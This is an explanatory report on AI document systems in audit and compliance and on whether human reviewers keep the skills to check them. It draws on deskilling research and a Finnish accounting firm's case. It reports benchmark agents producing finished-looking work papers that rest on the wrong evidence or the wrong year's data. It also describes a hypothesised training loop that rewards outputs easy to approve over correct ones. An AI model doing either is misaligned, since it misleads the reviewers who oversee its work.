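# Automation of document work, the loss of checking skills, and the training of people who supervise AI document systems

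## What AI document systems do and what is left for people to check

An AI document system is software that classifies documents, extracts data from them, compares them, summarises them or drafts new ones. Businesses use such systems on invoices, contracts, bank statements, identity papers and minutes of meetings. Auditors use the same records to judge whether a company's accounts are right, and compliance staff use them to judge whether it is obeying the law. The software makes mistakes, so organisations have people check its output. Those people need checking skill, which is the ability to find a given kind of error in a document or in an AI system's output without help from the tool. Many of today's reviewers learned this skill by doing by hand the work that the software now does. It is disputed whether the skill can survive without that manual work.

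### A supplier invoice

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes how one current product handles an invoice that a supplier emails as a PDF. The software watches a mailbox and picks up the attachment (capture). It separates invoices from other papers and files anything it can't identify under "unknown document type" (classification). It then uses optical character recognition, which turns the image of a page into text, to get the supplier's name, the dates, the amounts and the line items (extraction). According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the software searches the company's records for a supplier with an identical tax registration number or a similar name and address. If exact matching fails, it also searches past transactions. It suggests a ledger account for each line and writes a draft.

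If no supplier fits, the software stops and prompts a supervisor for input. It can create a new supplier record, but the record stays blocked until somebody approves it, which usually means phoning the supplier's finance department. A person must also approve turning a draft into a purchase invoice, and the software never posts an invoice to the accounts by itself. Microsoft may relax these requirements, since its flow chart marks some of the steps as ones it intends to make optional eventually.

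Unlike many others, this product doesn't match invoices against orders. IBM describes the two usual forms of matching. Two-way matching compares the invoice with the purchase order, and three-way matching also checks the goods receipt, which confirms that the delivery arrived. Small differences are common, so the software accepts those within a set tolerance. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists one program that does this matching and another that resolves failed matches itself or suggests resolutions to the user based on earlier cases.

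Whether a person sees the invoice depends mostly on a confidence score, a number that the software attaches to each field it reads. AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract*, the manual for an Amazon service, lists the triggers for human review that a customer can set: a score in a chosen range, a missing field, or random selection. Documents that have a low score or break a rule go to the exception queue, where a reviewer corrects or approves them. In a fully automatic set-up, the rest are processed without human review.

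An item with a high confidence score can still be wrong. Engineers call a system calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 98% of the items it scores at 98% should be right. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), an essay on Northeastern University's site whose author works with the invoice-software vendor PredictAP, points out that good calibration overall doesn't make the score on any single invoice accurate, because invoices differ in too many ways for anyone to say which ones are "comparable". Even a perfectly calibrated system makes errors. If 1,000 invoices score 98% and people review only those below 95%, about twenty of the invoices will be wrong and nobody will review them.

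The final safeguard is random sampling regardless of scores, which AWS recommends as a way to audit the model. Hyperscience's *Document Processing Subflow Settings*, the manual for a rival product, shows a rate of 5% for one such check. At that rate, the sample would contain one of the twenty wrong invoices on average, and it would contain none a little over a third of the time. Sampling can therefore estimate how often the system errs, but it won't find most of the individual errors.

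An AI system can read a document correctly and still make an error. *TRACE* (2026) describes an illustrative case in which an AI agent checks a $45,000 consulting invoice. The supplier is on the approved list, the purchase order shows the same amount, and the agent records the three-way match as satisfied. But the agent is following a written procedure with an outdated limit. Current policy requires the procurement department to review anything over $25,000. The supplier's record flags this requirement, and the order still shows procurement approval as pending. Because every field is legible and every number agrees, a low reading score would not send this invoice to a person. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to know the policy or question why the approval is pending.

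### A customer contract

Auditors also read a sample of a company's contracts, because the contract terms often determine when accounting rules allow the company to count money from a customer as revenue. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, describes an imaginary firm that uses AI to choose the sample.

For a contract such as a three-year software licence with a refund clause, the tool first cuts the text into labelled passages so that later steps can cite them. A language model then extracts the passages that may signal risk, using a prompt that specialists wrote. Some terms count as risk indicators whenever they appear, such as a refund term or a contract length over a set limit. Others need judgement, such as whether the licence and its support are separate promises, and the model evaluates each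 of these under its own prompt. A simple calculation turns the weighted indicators into a risk score, and contracts that score above a threshold go to the auditor for testing.

The model can refer a passage to the auditor when its confidence is too low. Otherwise, nobody reviews the sorting contract by contract. The auditor checks whether the overall result fits what they know of the company and, while testing the chosen contracts, watches for signs that the tool has sorted badly. The imaginary firm accepts this because it tested the tool beforehand and expects it to perform similarly in use. Contracts that scored low still get little checking, and an auditor can notice that a list looks odd only if they know roughly what a normal list for that company looks like.

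### What language models and agents add

Earlier document software mostly read fields from forms. Large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it, can also handle ordinary prose. They are typically used on board minutes because these "can go to hundreds of pages", according to a partner at a mid-sized firm quoted in *Are businesses expecting too much of AI?* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. In another of the FRC's examples, a tool summarises each meeting, finds themes across all of them, and combines the summaries and themes, with citations to the minutes. The auditor must still read the minutes, because the firm in the example doubted that current models were consistent enough to replace that step. The auditor therefore uses the summary mainly to decide which parts to read most closely.

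An agent goes further by pursuing a goal over several steps, with some freedom to choose them, and people step in only at agreed control points. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of such agents, includes most of the invoice process as one task. The agent must match six invoices line by line against orders and goods receipts, list every discrepancy, post only the invoices that match fully, and submit a report. Partway through, a correction to one goods receipt for rejected units turns a matching invoice into a mismatch.

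Agents also draft work papers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record what they examined and concluded. As of late 2026, the best agents do in minutes what takes a junior auditor hours. Most of the content is right, but roughly three in ten of their work papers contain at least one error that matters. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by the company Modus Audit, reports these figures. It tested eleven models using the files of invented companies, 179 files on average, and a blank work paper of the kind that firms assign to junior staff. A work paper passed only if it met all of about ten checks.

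At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 met 96% of the checks and passed 69% of the papers on a single attempt. It passed all eight attempts on only 44% of them. GPT-6 Astra went from 44% at medium effort to 71% at maximum effort. Difficulty varied widely by subject. Averaged over all the models, 95% of papers on the completeness of journal entries passed, compared with 8% on revenue and 4% on money owed by customers. The study gives no pass rate for human juniors, so it doesn't show whether a first-year associate would do better.

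Some agents made errors that still left the reviewer with a work paper that looked finished. Some traced customers' payments to a report the client had prepared, although the bank statement was available. Others lacked the records a procedure called for and did the work on the wrong year's transactions, when an auditor should have left the item open.

Results were weaker on bookkeeping. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) found in July that the best model met 56% of the criteria on month-end tasks, and that no model got more than 2.6% of tasks fully right in all eight attempts. Newer models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November and announced as an advance in finance among other fields. It can take in a million tokens at once, enough for well over a thousand pages. It leads Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*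 with 69%, but the leaderboard tests financial analysts' research, not audit work. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) provides a narrow measure of contract review. Claude Opus 5.5 was shown single clauses from Japanese model contracts and raised 48% of the points in the official commentary, as graded by Claude Opus 5.5 itself.

### Who does the checking

In an audit firm, associates in their first years gather evidence and fill in work papers. Seniors and managers review those papers, choosing what to look at closely because redoing everything would take too long. They are responsible for the quality of the file, and a partner signs the audit opinion. When an AI agent drafts the work paper, the associate reviews the draft, and the manager then reviews work that the associate has checked but not written.

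Internal auditors work for the organisation and answer to its board for whether its controls work. For the invoice system, they would ask who clears the exception queue and whether anyone actually samples the approved items. Banks also employ anti-money-laundering analysts, who take alerts about unusual transactions, read the statements and the customer's file, and decide whether the bank should report the matter to the authorities. Customer-identity analysts compare passports, company registers and ownership charts with what a customer has declared, and are responsible for which customers the bank accepts. Quality reviewers re-examine a share of both groups' closed cases and report how many were handled incorrectly.

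Document work also used to train the people who did it. The audit apprenticeship is the clearest example. A graduate joined a firm, in Britain usually on a three-year training contract, studied for professional exams, and spent much of the week "vouching", which meant tracing amounts in the ledger back to the invoice, the customer's order and the shipping record. A senior sent the work paper back with questions, such as why a date was missing or why two amounts differed, and the associate found the answers. A few years later, the associate was reviewing other people's work. Firms also ran courses, but associates learned largely from the files what an ordinary invoice looks like and which of a client's explanations to question further.

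Huang and colleagues estimate that a revenue work paper takes eight to twelve hours by hand; the median agent run took ten minutes. The client paid for those hours, and the associate learned during them. But some document work is very repetitive. *Learning from Accountants* describes clerks who faced a "big pile" of invoices every day, many following the same patterns and each needing full attention. It is unclear how much anyone learned from processing hundreds of similar bills.

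### Four things that people call deskilling

Arguments about AI and expertise often slide between four different problems, and evidence for one gets borrowed for another.

Skill erosion is the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work. For example, an audit manager who has read leases in full for ten years can spot a break clause that changes the accounting. After three years of reading only extracted summaries, she might miss that clause in a lease the tool hasn't processed. The FRC mentions the erosion of human expertise as a risk to firms, but sets it aside to focus on audit quality in individual engagements.

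Missed skill formation is a beginner's failure to acquire a skill, rather than the loss of one, because a tool did the work through which people used to learn it. An associate whose agent has always traced the payments may never have learned why a bank statement is better evidence than the client's own report. That associate would see nothing wrong with a work paper that relies on the client's report.

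Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output and to miss what it fails to flag. It can affect people whose checking skills are intact. An identity analyst who would notice two swapped letters in a passport surname if she compared the papers herself approves the file because the screen shows a 99% match. Testing her without the screen could separate this problem from skill erosion, because she would then find the error, but ordinary observation often can't. The partner who spoke to ICAEW worried that some very junior staff may use AI without checking its work, which could be due to automation bias or to not yet knowing how to check.

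The oldest sense of "deskilling" is about how employers redesign jobs more than how people lose skills. Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked in the metal trades, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers deliberately remove judgement from jobs, build it into procedures and machines that a few people control, and give the remaining work to cheaper workers. A bank does this if it replaces experienced money-laundering analysts with hourly staff who click through a fixed checklist on each alert, while a small central team writes the rules. This can happen without any analyst forgetting anything. The FRC's contract tool is slightly similar, since specialists write the prompts and set the risk weights, and the audit team must use them unchanged. But its stated purpose is better audits, and qualified auditors still test the contracts, so Braverman's description would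 fit only if the firm also gave that testing to cheaper staff.

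## Four views of what automation does to checking skill

The question of whether people can check work they no longer do is much older than AI document systems, and it has four main answers. Some researchers think checking skill erodes because people keep only the skills they practise. Many firms and software vendors think automation makes staff more skilled by removing drudgery and moving juniors to harder work sooner. Others say the effect depends on how a tool is built and used. The most radical view is that people should give up the skill once machines can do the checking more reliably, as the textile trade gave up handloom weaving. Several people who hold one of these views accept parts of another.

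### Erosion: the ironies of automation

The best-known argument for erosion is about industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at what happens to operators when engineers automate a production process that people used to control by hand. The engineers may regard operators as slow and unreliable, but still need them for the tasks that proved too hard to automate, and to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, yet skill fades without use. A once-experienced operator who has only been watching the controls may in effect be inexperienced again.

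Bainbridge argued that knowledge, like dexterity, fades unless people use it often. Working knowledge of a process also develops only when people act on it and see the results, so they forget most of what they learn in a classroom if they don't practise it. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of her day, and she reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Auditing may now be in the same position, since the managers who review AI-drafted work papers learned by vouching and their successors may not.

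Monitoring an automatic system is no easier than taking over from it. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company is also asking the operator to check a system that it installed because the system does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge thought operators could at most judge whether the computer's decisions looked acceptable, and that they couldn't do even this if human judgement was inadequate for the job in the first place.

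Some of Bainbridge's argument applies poorly to document work. Her operators often had seconds or minutes to act, and they struggled partly because they didn't know the current state of a process they hadn't been controlling. She thought people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers, and an auditor can usually open the original lease and spend another hour on it. But her point about knowledge still applies, because the extra hour is of little use to someone who doesn't know how a break clause affects the accounts.

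She thought the decline was avoidable. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if managers thought that absurd, practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get any practice.

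### Erosion in accounting: the theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers developed a more detailed version of the argument. In the 1980s the large professional firms promoted expert systems, programs that captured specialists' knowledge for others to use, as a way to cut labour costs and share expertise. About a decade later the firms had almost entirely abandoned them. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why, and to predict how such "decision aids" would affect the people who relied on them. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) kept the theory's eight propositions, reworded the early ones and added explanations for the later ones.

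| Proposition | Situation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user has low to moderate experience | The less experience, the more the user relies on the system |
| 2 | The user has moderate to high experience | The more complex the task, the more the user relies on the system |
| 3 | As in 2, and the task is complex | The more familiar the system, the more the user relies on it |
| 4 | As in 3, and the system is familiar | The closer the system's method is to the one the user would expect of an expert, the more the user relies on it |
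| 5 | The user's expertise doesn't match the system's | The less expert the user, the greater the risk of a poor decision |
| 6 | The user's expertise matches the system's | More reliance goes with better decisions |
| 7 | The user keeps using the system for a long time | The user loses skill, or fails to gain it, in that field |
| 8 | A whole profession uses such systems for a long time | The profession's knowledge grows more slowly |

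The first four propositions are about reliance, which here means the extent to which people take a system's reasoning and output into account when they form their own decision. Beginners rely on the system because they have no other way to do the task. Experienced people have a choice, and for an easy task the system may not be worth the trouble. For a hard task, they will use it if they know it well and its approach to the problem is sensible. For example, an anti-money-laundering analyst who always looks at the pattern of transfers over several months would probably ignore a tool that scores each transfer separately.

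Sutton and colleagues report strong support for this part of the theory, including a study of more than 100,000 credit risk assessments. They also cite an experiment by Jensen and colleagues that fits it less well. Experts in that experiment relied on a decision aid to some degree but showed no sign of looking up how it worked, so it is unclear how they could have judged its method.

Staff also have less choice than before, because many firms now require them to use the firm's system. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) argue in *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* that if staff never develop expertise while using the system, all staff will eventually be beginners, who have to rely on it.

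#### Why beginners and experts differ

Proposition 5 is about a system that contains expertise its user lacks. A beginner using such a system often has to gather and interpret the facts that go into it, may do this wrongly, and then can't tell whether the answer is reasonable. For example, an associate who has never worked on leases might enter the wrong start date and accept a liability that a manager would immediately recognize as too high.

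Sutton and colleagues added several reasons for this. Beginners put their effort into completing the software's steps and have less left for the decision. They are also prone to automation bias. Software that leads them through a fixed sequence makes this worse, although beginners tend to prefer it. They also come to overrate their knowledge, because an answer they find quickly feels like something they already knew. Much of the support for this last claim comes from studies of internet search engine users, and Sutton and colleagues accept that it still needs testing on professional software.

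An expert can treat the same system as a colleague. Each may notice something the other has missed, and research on audit and other judgements suggests that pairs decide better than individuals. In one study of insolvency practitioners, a system made novices' judgements more biased, while experts used its advice to correct biases they already had.

This benefit lasts only while the expert stays involved. If the software lets experts leave the work to it whenever they trust it, they tend to do so more often, especially under time pressure. After a long enough break, they are closer to beginners, with a beginner's weaknesses, and Proposition 6 can stop applying to them.

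#### Long-term effects on people and professions

Proposition 7 covers both skill erosion and missed skill formation. Sutton and colleagues explain both by arguing that expertise consists of knowing the patterns that underlie particular cases. An experienced auditor may see the same problem in a software company and a shoe wholesaler if both report a jump in sales just before year-end and have let customers return the goods. Beginners build these patterns by working through many cases, and experts retain them by recalling them.

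Software can remove the opportunities to do either. Dividing a task among several people and programs has a similar effect, because nobody then sees how the whole task fits together. Systems that can't explain their reasoning are likely to make the loss worse. Sutton and colleagues support this view with tests on auditors and the case of a finance department that struggled to resume a task after withdrawing the software that had done it. They point out that skill loss in experts is hard to study, because any decline comes long after a system is first used.

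Proposition 8 extends the argument to a whole profession. Knowledge advances when many experts share ideas and disagree. If they have all learned from the same system, their ideas may become more alike. Most systems also only automate what the profession already does. Suppose every large audit firm used the same list of risk indicators to sort contracts, like the one in the FRC's imaginary firm. The specialists who wrote the list would have learned what to include by reading contracts. If auditors stopped reading the low-scoring contracts, a new kind of risky term could go unnoticed for years.

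This is the hardest proposition to test, and Sutton and colleagues themselves ask how anyone would know that a field had stagnated. They also acknowledge that designing new systems could produce new knowledge, as when medical software finds patterns in research results that people had not seen. This exception is more important now than it was in 1998 because current systems learn from data, while expert systems mostly repeated what specialists had put into them.

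### Erosion under AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper based on other people's research, with no new experiment.

An agent produces plans, intermediate results and requests for permission faster than a person can properly read them. That person often wants the job finished but is responsible for stopping it if something is wrong. After many requests, people start approving without paying much attention. They take shortcuts, such as trusting an answer because it reads fluently or has citations. They also get less practice at weighing evidence themselves, so the next error is harder to see.

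Mitchell and colleagues also describe how reviewers could change the software. Developers often judge agents partly by whether users approve their output, and they may use those approvals in training. A tired reviewer might approve a confident summary without checking it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training could favour summaries that are easy to approve over summaries that are right. An invoice-software company would run this risk if it trained its product on how many drafts went through without edits. This couldn't happen in Bainbridge's plants, because their controls didn't learn from the operators. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened in a working system.

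They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, but an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and keeping track of a plan in progress is harder than judging a document. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first reply seems stronger for an agent that posts invoices than for one that only drafts a work paper, because a finished draft is a document that people can evaluate in their own time. Much of their evidence comes from programmers and people writing essays with chatbots. It makes the same decline plausible in audit and compliance but does not measure it there.

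### Upgrading: less drudgery and earlier judgement

According to the upgrading view, the old work taught people slowly. A junior who spends months tracing invoices sees many ordinary ones and few odd ones. If software goes through all the transactions and picks out the odd ones, the junior can see more of them in weeks than earlier juniors saw in years. Thomson Reuters, which sells software to auditors, makes this case at the greatest length in *The AI evolution in audit*. It argues that juniors will also become more sceptical, because they must question an AI system's output as strictly as they question what a client tells them, and that they can work on risk assessment and advise clients from their first day.

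The company supports this with examples from the history of accounting. When electronic calculators spread in the 1970s, critics feared that accountants would lose their arithmetic skills. Spreadsheets later took over complex calculations, and in the 2000s company-wide record systems took over much routine processing. Thomson Reuters says that each time, accountants used the hours they saved for analysis and advice.

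Audit firms describe their own recruits in similar terms. Jenn Kosar, who leads AI assurance at PwC, told Business Insider that new staff would be "almost instantaneously becoming reviewers and supervisors", according to a report on the website SightsIn Plus. She expected juniors to be working like fourth-year staff within three years. PwC Australia says that AI has cut repetitive tasks and lets graduates do more valuable work with clients at the start of their careers. In Bloomberg Government's *PwC Coaches New Tax Associates on AI Tools in US Training Effort* (2025), PwC calls the new associate's role "somewhat elevated" and adds that it has to train people to work and think differently. PwC sells audits that use AI and competes for graduates, so it has two reasons to describe the change favourably.

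The professional bodies have published similar views. ICAEW's *Why we still need junior accountants in the age of AI* (2026) quotes David Shogelola of the recruitment firm Robert Half, who says that juniors now spend less time entering data and more time reviewing output and spotting anomalies. But Jess Larsen, a consultant quoted in the same article, says that entry-level staff now have a bigger jump to make before they are effective, and that managers arguably have to supervise them more closely. Upgrading juniors to reviewers means they have to learn faster, and in some other way, what their predecessors learned from years of doing the work.

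Economic data offer some support. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two American jobs that seemed likely to disappear when offices got computers. Over about four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Accounting software took over the filing and simple arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations, so the job required more expertise and fewer people qualified for it. Scanners and stock systems took over the harder parts of inventory work, such as tracking and pricing, and left the clerks to count stock and fill shelves.

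Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. The Next Web reports similar, more recent findings from PwC. In more than a billion job advertisements, jobs that demand more human expertise were growing twice as fast as jobs in which AI lets novices do the work. Employers in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) expected the trend to reach checking too, with new oversight duties as well as the automation of routine tasks.

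None of this shows that automation made anyone better at checking. Accounting clerks' average pay could rise because the less expert clerks left, and Autor and Thompson say that this kind of automation does push them out. The wage figures also can't show how the next generation learned to do a difficult reconciliation without years of easy ones. Thomson Reuters' statistics measure returns on investment and professionals' expectations, not skill. Its claim about odd transactions is plausible and would be easy to test, but people may need to see a lot of ordinary invoices before they can tell why an odd one is odd.

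### Design: what the tool takes over and what it leaves

If the effect on a job depends on which tasks are automated, the effect on learning might too. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) presents an economic model in which novices do routine tasks for experts and pick up knowledge that nobody has written down. Automating those tasks removes some of the novices' opportunities to learn. But some routine tasks involve no meaningful contact with the expert and teach nothing. Automating these makes production more efficient without weakening the transfer of knowledge, and may strengthen it. Experts with fewer novices to supervise may also teach each one better.

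In an audit firm, this would be a reason to automate work on the hundredth near-identical electricity bill and have juniors keep doing the work paper that a senior sends back with questions. The model can't show which tasks belong in which group, so firms would have to find out by watching what their juniors learn.

Alongside their theory of dominance, Sutton, Arnold and Holt hold that the way a tool presents its work may matter as much as which tasks it takes over. In their 2018 essay, they asked researchers to build systems that teach people during ordinary work. Researchers had by then spent about thirty years adding explanations to expert systems, and users had learned modestly more or, in some studies, no more. Explanations seemed to work better when they suited the user's level of knowledge and appeared automatically without getting in the way. Novices' understanding also moved closer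 to that of experts when screens grouped information the way an expert would. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018) combined the two methods in *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*. Sutton, Arnold and Holt report that this brought a significant improvement, but they still describe the gains from this line of work as incremental.

Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to do more of the thinking themselves. In one proposal, reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. A contract reviewer, for example, would mark the clauses that worried her, then compare them with the AI system's list. She would learn what she had missed, and her employer would have a record of what she can find unaided. Organisations could also plant known errors in the agent's output and have staff regularly do the underlying task without AI. Mitchell and colleagues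 think better explanations and fuller logs are not enough, partly because using them requires the judgement that is eroding.

These measures take time, and firms buy document software to save time. One suggestion is to slow software down so that users think more, but Sutton and colleagues reject this as unacceptable in professional work that depends on efficiency. Users may also dislike such measures. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that do less to prevent over-reliance.

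Bainbridge had raised a related worry about computer displays. People remember information better when they have had to think about what it means, so users might learn little from a display that is effortless to understand. A clear AI summary of a 200-page set of minutes could have the same drawback. If so, people may learn least from the fastest and most pleasant tool, and competition between vendors won't fix that unless customers ask for learning as well as speed.

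Firms could leave the tool as it is and train juniors separately. *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI*, from the vendor's research arm, the Thomson Reuters Institute, argues that juniors can no longer pick up judgement "by osmosis" and recommends replacing the old apprenticeship with deliberate training that uses simulations. This is a more cautious position than claiming that the tools themselves speed up learning. It also implies that firms would need a budget for training, a cost that was partly hidden in the hours billed to clients under the old apprenticeship.

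### Letting go: skills that are no longer worth their upkeep

Richard and Daniel Susskind, who wrote a 2015 book on the future of the professions, come closest to defending the loss of checking skills. In Sutton and colleagues' summary, they argue that automation makes expert help affordable to people and companies that professional firms don't serve, and that the disruption harms only the professionals. On this view, the public needs reliable accounts but has no separate interest in whether accountants could produce them without a computer.

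This leads to a strong argument against preserving checking skill for its own sake. Keeping the skill takes hours of manual practice every year and slows work. If a machine finds more errors than a trained person does, including most of those the person would have found, the practice brings very little benefit. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows in a formal model that an organisation can rationally keep less human skill as its automated checker improves, although it then catches fewer errors when the checker fails.

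People have given up many skills in the past. Autor and Thompson describe craftsmen who spent decades mastering their trades before factories destroyed the value of their skills. In Britain, factories wiped out the handloom weavers quite quickly after 1815, and nobody now trains handloom weavers as a backup for power looms. Autor and Thompson don't recommend giving up expertise, and they stress the harm to workers, since working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. But preserving a skill may not be worthwhile for customers, even when losing it hurts the workers who have it.

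Thomson Reuters uses the calculator to show that accountants moved up to more skilled work. But they could do that because hardly anyone needed to check a calculator's sums by hand, so the example supports upgrading only where people can safely lose the old skill.

Sutton and colleagues, who are among the researchers most worried about deskilling, partly accept this view in their 2018 essay. They suggest that it may be wrong to judge expertise by what a person's brain can do alone, and that a future professional might be an expert at choosing and combining AI components. But they add that such a person would still need the deep knowledge of the field that experts have today.

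Auditing differs from weaving because shareholders can't tell a careful audit from a careless one by reading the auditor's opinion, whereas people who buy cloth can see and feel whether it is good, even if they have never used a loom. An audit error may be discovered years later or never, so somebody has to check the work before shareholders rely on it. A second machine could do so, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

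Mitchell and colleagues also argue for keeping human overseers because current rules require them and because flexible systems will always fail sometimes. The rules are a weak reason, since governments can change them and a legal duty to have a reviewer doesn't make the reviewer useful. The failures are a better reason, at least for now, given how often the best agents' work papers failed in Huang and colleagues' test. Machines have long been more reliable than people at adding up a column of figures, but not yet at preparing a complete revenue work paper. The argument for letting checking skills fade may therefore be right about some skills and premature about others.

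### Where the four views disagree on the facts

Much of the disagreement is about things that researchers can measure:

- Do experienced staff lose skills they stop using? Bainbridge and the theory of technology dominance predict that they do. Supporters of upgrading expect staff to keep the skills that matter by using them on harder cases.
- Do beginners learn less when the tool does the work? Thomson Reuters expects them to learn faster. The design researchers expect different results from different tools and habits of use, as Shen and Tamkin found among programmers who learned a new software library with AI help.
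- Do human reviewers catch the errors that AI systems make in documents? PwC's plan to turn new recruits into reviewers depends on it. If people with intact skills also miss the errors, preserving skill will not be enough.
- Do firms still hire enough beginners to supply the next generation of reviewers? Birchall (2026), in *Companies risk a CFO talent crisis by automating junior finance roles*, reports that finance chiefs are rethinking how they hire and develop juniors, because AI is replacing the work that trained their predecessors. A tool that teaches well is no help to people whom nobody hires.
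- How much checking skill is worth keeping as machine checkers improve? The answer depends on how often the checkers fail, whether anyone notices, and how long people would need to relearn the work.
- What do employers now ask for? If upgrading is happening, audit and compliance jobs should require more judgement from juniors than they used to, and not only familiarity with AI tools.
- Which kinds of training keep or rebuild the skill, and do professional qualifications test whether people have it? Bainbridge's remedies of manual practice and simulators are useful only if what people learn from them carries over to real documents.

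## Do experienced staff lose skills they stop using?

Experienced staff probably lose skills when reliable software takes over a whole task, but the evidence from document work is limited. The best evidence comes from one accounting firm, which withdrew software that did a complex job and only then found that its accountants could no longer do the job themselves. Researchers have measured the effect in medicine, but their results conflict.

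### The firm that withdrew its software

The firm is Finnish, with nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described it first in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and at greater length in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). One of its units keeps the books of other companies, including energy companies with complex accounts.

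The task was fixed-asset accounting, which spreads the cost of things like machines and buildings over the years a company uses them. It is hard in Finland because a company's accounts and its tax return can treat the same asset differently. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. The client's accounts might write off €10,000 in the first year while its tax return deducts €25,000. The accountant has to record and track the €15,000 difference. Otherwise, the mismatch can grow for years and become very hard to trace. The law and the tax office give little practical guidance, so accountants learned the job mostly by doing it.

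The firm's accountants did much of this work by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. An accountant entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures and filled in a report that looked exactly like the tax office's form. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed. The program also supplied answers to questions that the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant recalled just copying and pasting them.

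In 2015 senior managers replaced this program and the main accounting system with a single new system because they wanted one standard platform. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. They had asked for some of the old features but couldn't list everything they needed, because they didn't know everything the old program did. One missing function recorded the differences between accounts and tax. According to one accountant, the people planning the change had called it a "luxury feature" and left it out.

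Some months later, clients and the tax office started asking why the balance sheets didn't add up. Nobody had recorded the differences, and according to the 2018 account this had gone on for two years. The firm's best expert on the old program had disliked the decision and left soon after it, so the firm had to bring in consultants from the program's vendor to trace the errors and correct the tax reports.

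The researchers discovered this by accident. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 people at the firm about automation in general, and three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do fixed-asset work without the program. The researchers followed this up until September 2020, by which time they had done 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at the vendor and one at the national association of accounting firms. Companies rarely let outsiders study such failures, which is partly why there are so few cases.

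### How the skill faded without anyone noticing

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the accountants had stopped paying attention in three ways. First, they lost awareness of how the program turned the data they typed in into a report. The program could display its reasoning, but they rarely looked. Second, they stopped keeping up their competence. One accountant often stopped listening during internal training on new tax rules because the software already took them into account. Third, they stopped assessing the output. They sent the reports to the tax office without further examination, even though they were legally responsible for them.

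The researchers explain the decline with a causal-loop model, a diagram of causes that feed back on one another. Written out as a chain, it goes like this:

1. The task is a burden, because the tax rules and the clients' assets are complicated.
2. Accountants hand the task to software, which lightens the burden at once. Doing the work attentively would also lighten it, since practice makes the task easier, but that takes much longer.
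3. The software works well, so the accountants see no reason to worry.
4. They follow the work less closely, let their knowledge of the rules lapse and stop checking the results.
5. Their skill declines.
6. The task would now be harder than before if they had to do it themselves, so they depend on the software even more.

Managers' complacency creates another loop. The hours that the software saves improve the firm's results, so managers see no problem either and don't insist on training, which gives the accountants even less reason to pay attention. In system dynamics, the field this kind of diagram comes from, practice and software are both "balancing" loops because each reduces the burden. The complacency of staff and of managers creates "reinforcing" loops, in which a decline leads to more decline.

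As a precaution, this firm had made one accountant the program's "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others. But managers only encouraged the rest to attend courses, and nobody assessed their skills. The arrangement also left much of the knowledge with one person, who could resign.

Nobody noticed, mainly because the software hardly ever went wrong. Before 2008, the tax office regularly asked about errors and unclear entries. These queries were a nuisance, but the accountants learned from them what they had misunderstood. Once the program was in place, the queries almost stopped. One accountant with 15 years at the firm told the researchers that "there was no danger" because the program worked. *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI...* (Athow, 2025) quotes Penttinen as calling it "too perfect".

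The program's explanations may even have made things worse. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the accountants felt reassured because they could look up the program's reasoning, which made them more willing to rely on the program without looking. This is a problem for designers who hope that explanations will teach people during ordinary work, because people have little reason to open an explanation when the answer is always right.

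### Relearning the work

The accountants slowly recovered their skills. They could still open old client files in the program's offline version, so they compared its past results with their own new calculations. They copied its report forms into spreadsheets to work out the logic behind them. They read the program's manual and the tax regulations, asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law, and solved example cases together in workshops. Managers sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses and this time made attendance compulsory. The team also wrote its own manuals, and the firm bought advice from the vendor on the hardest cases.

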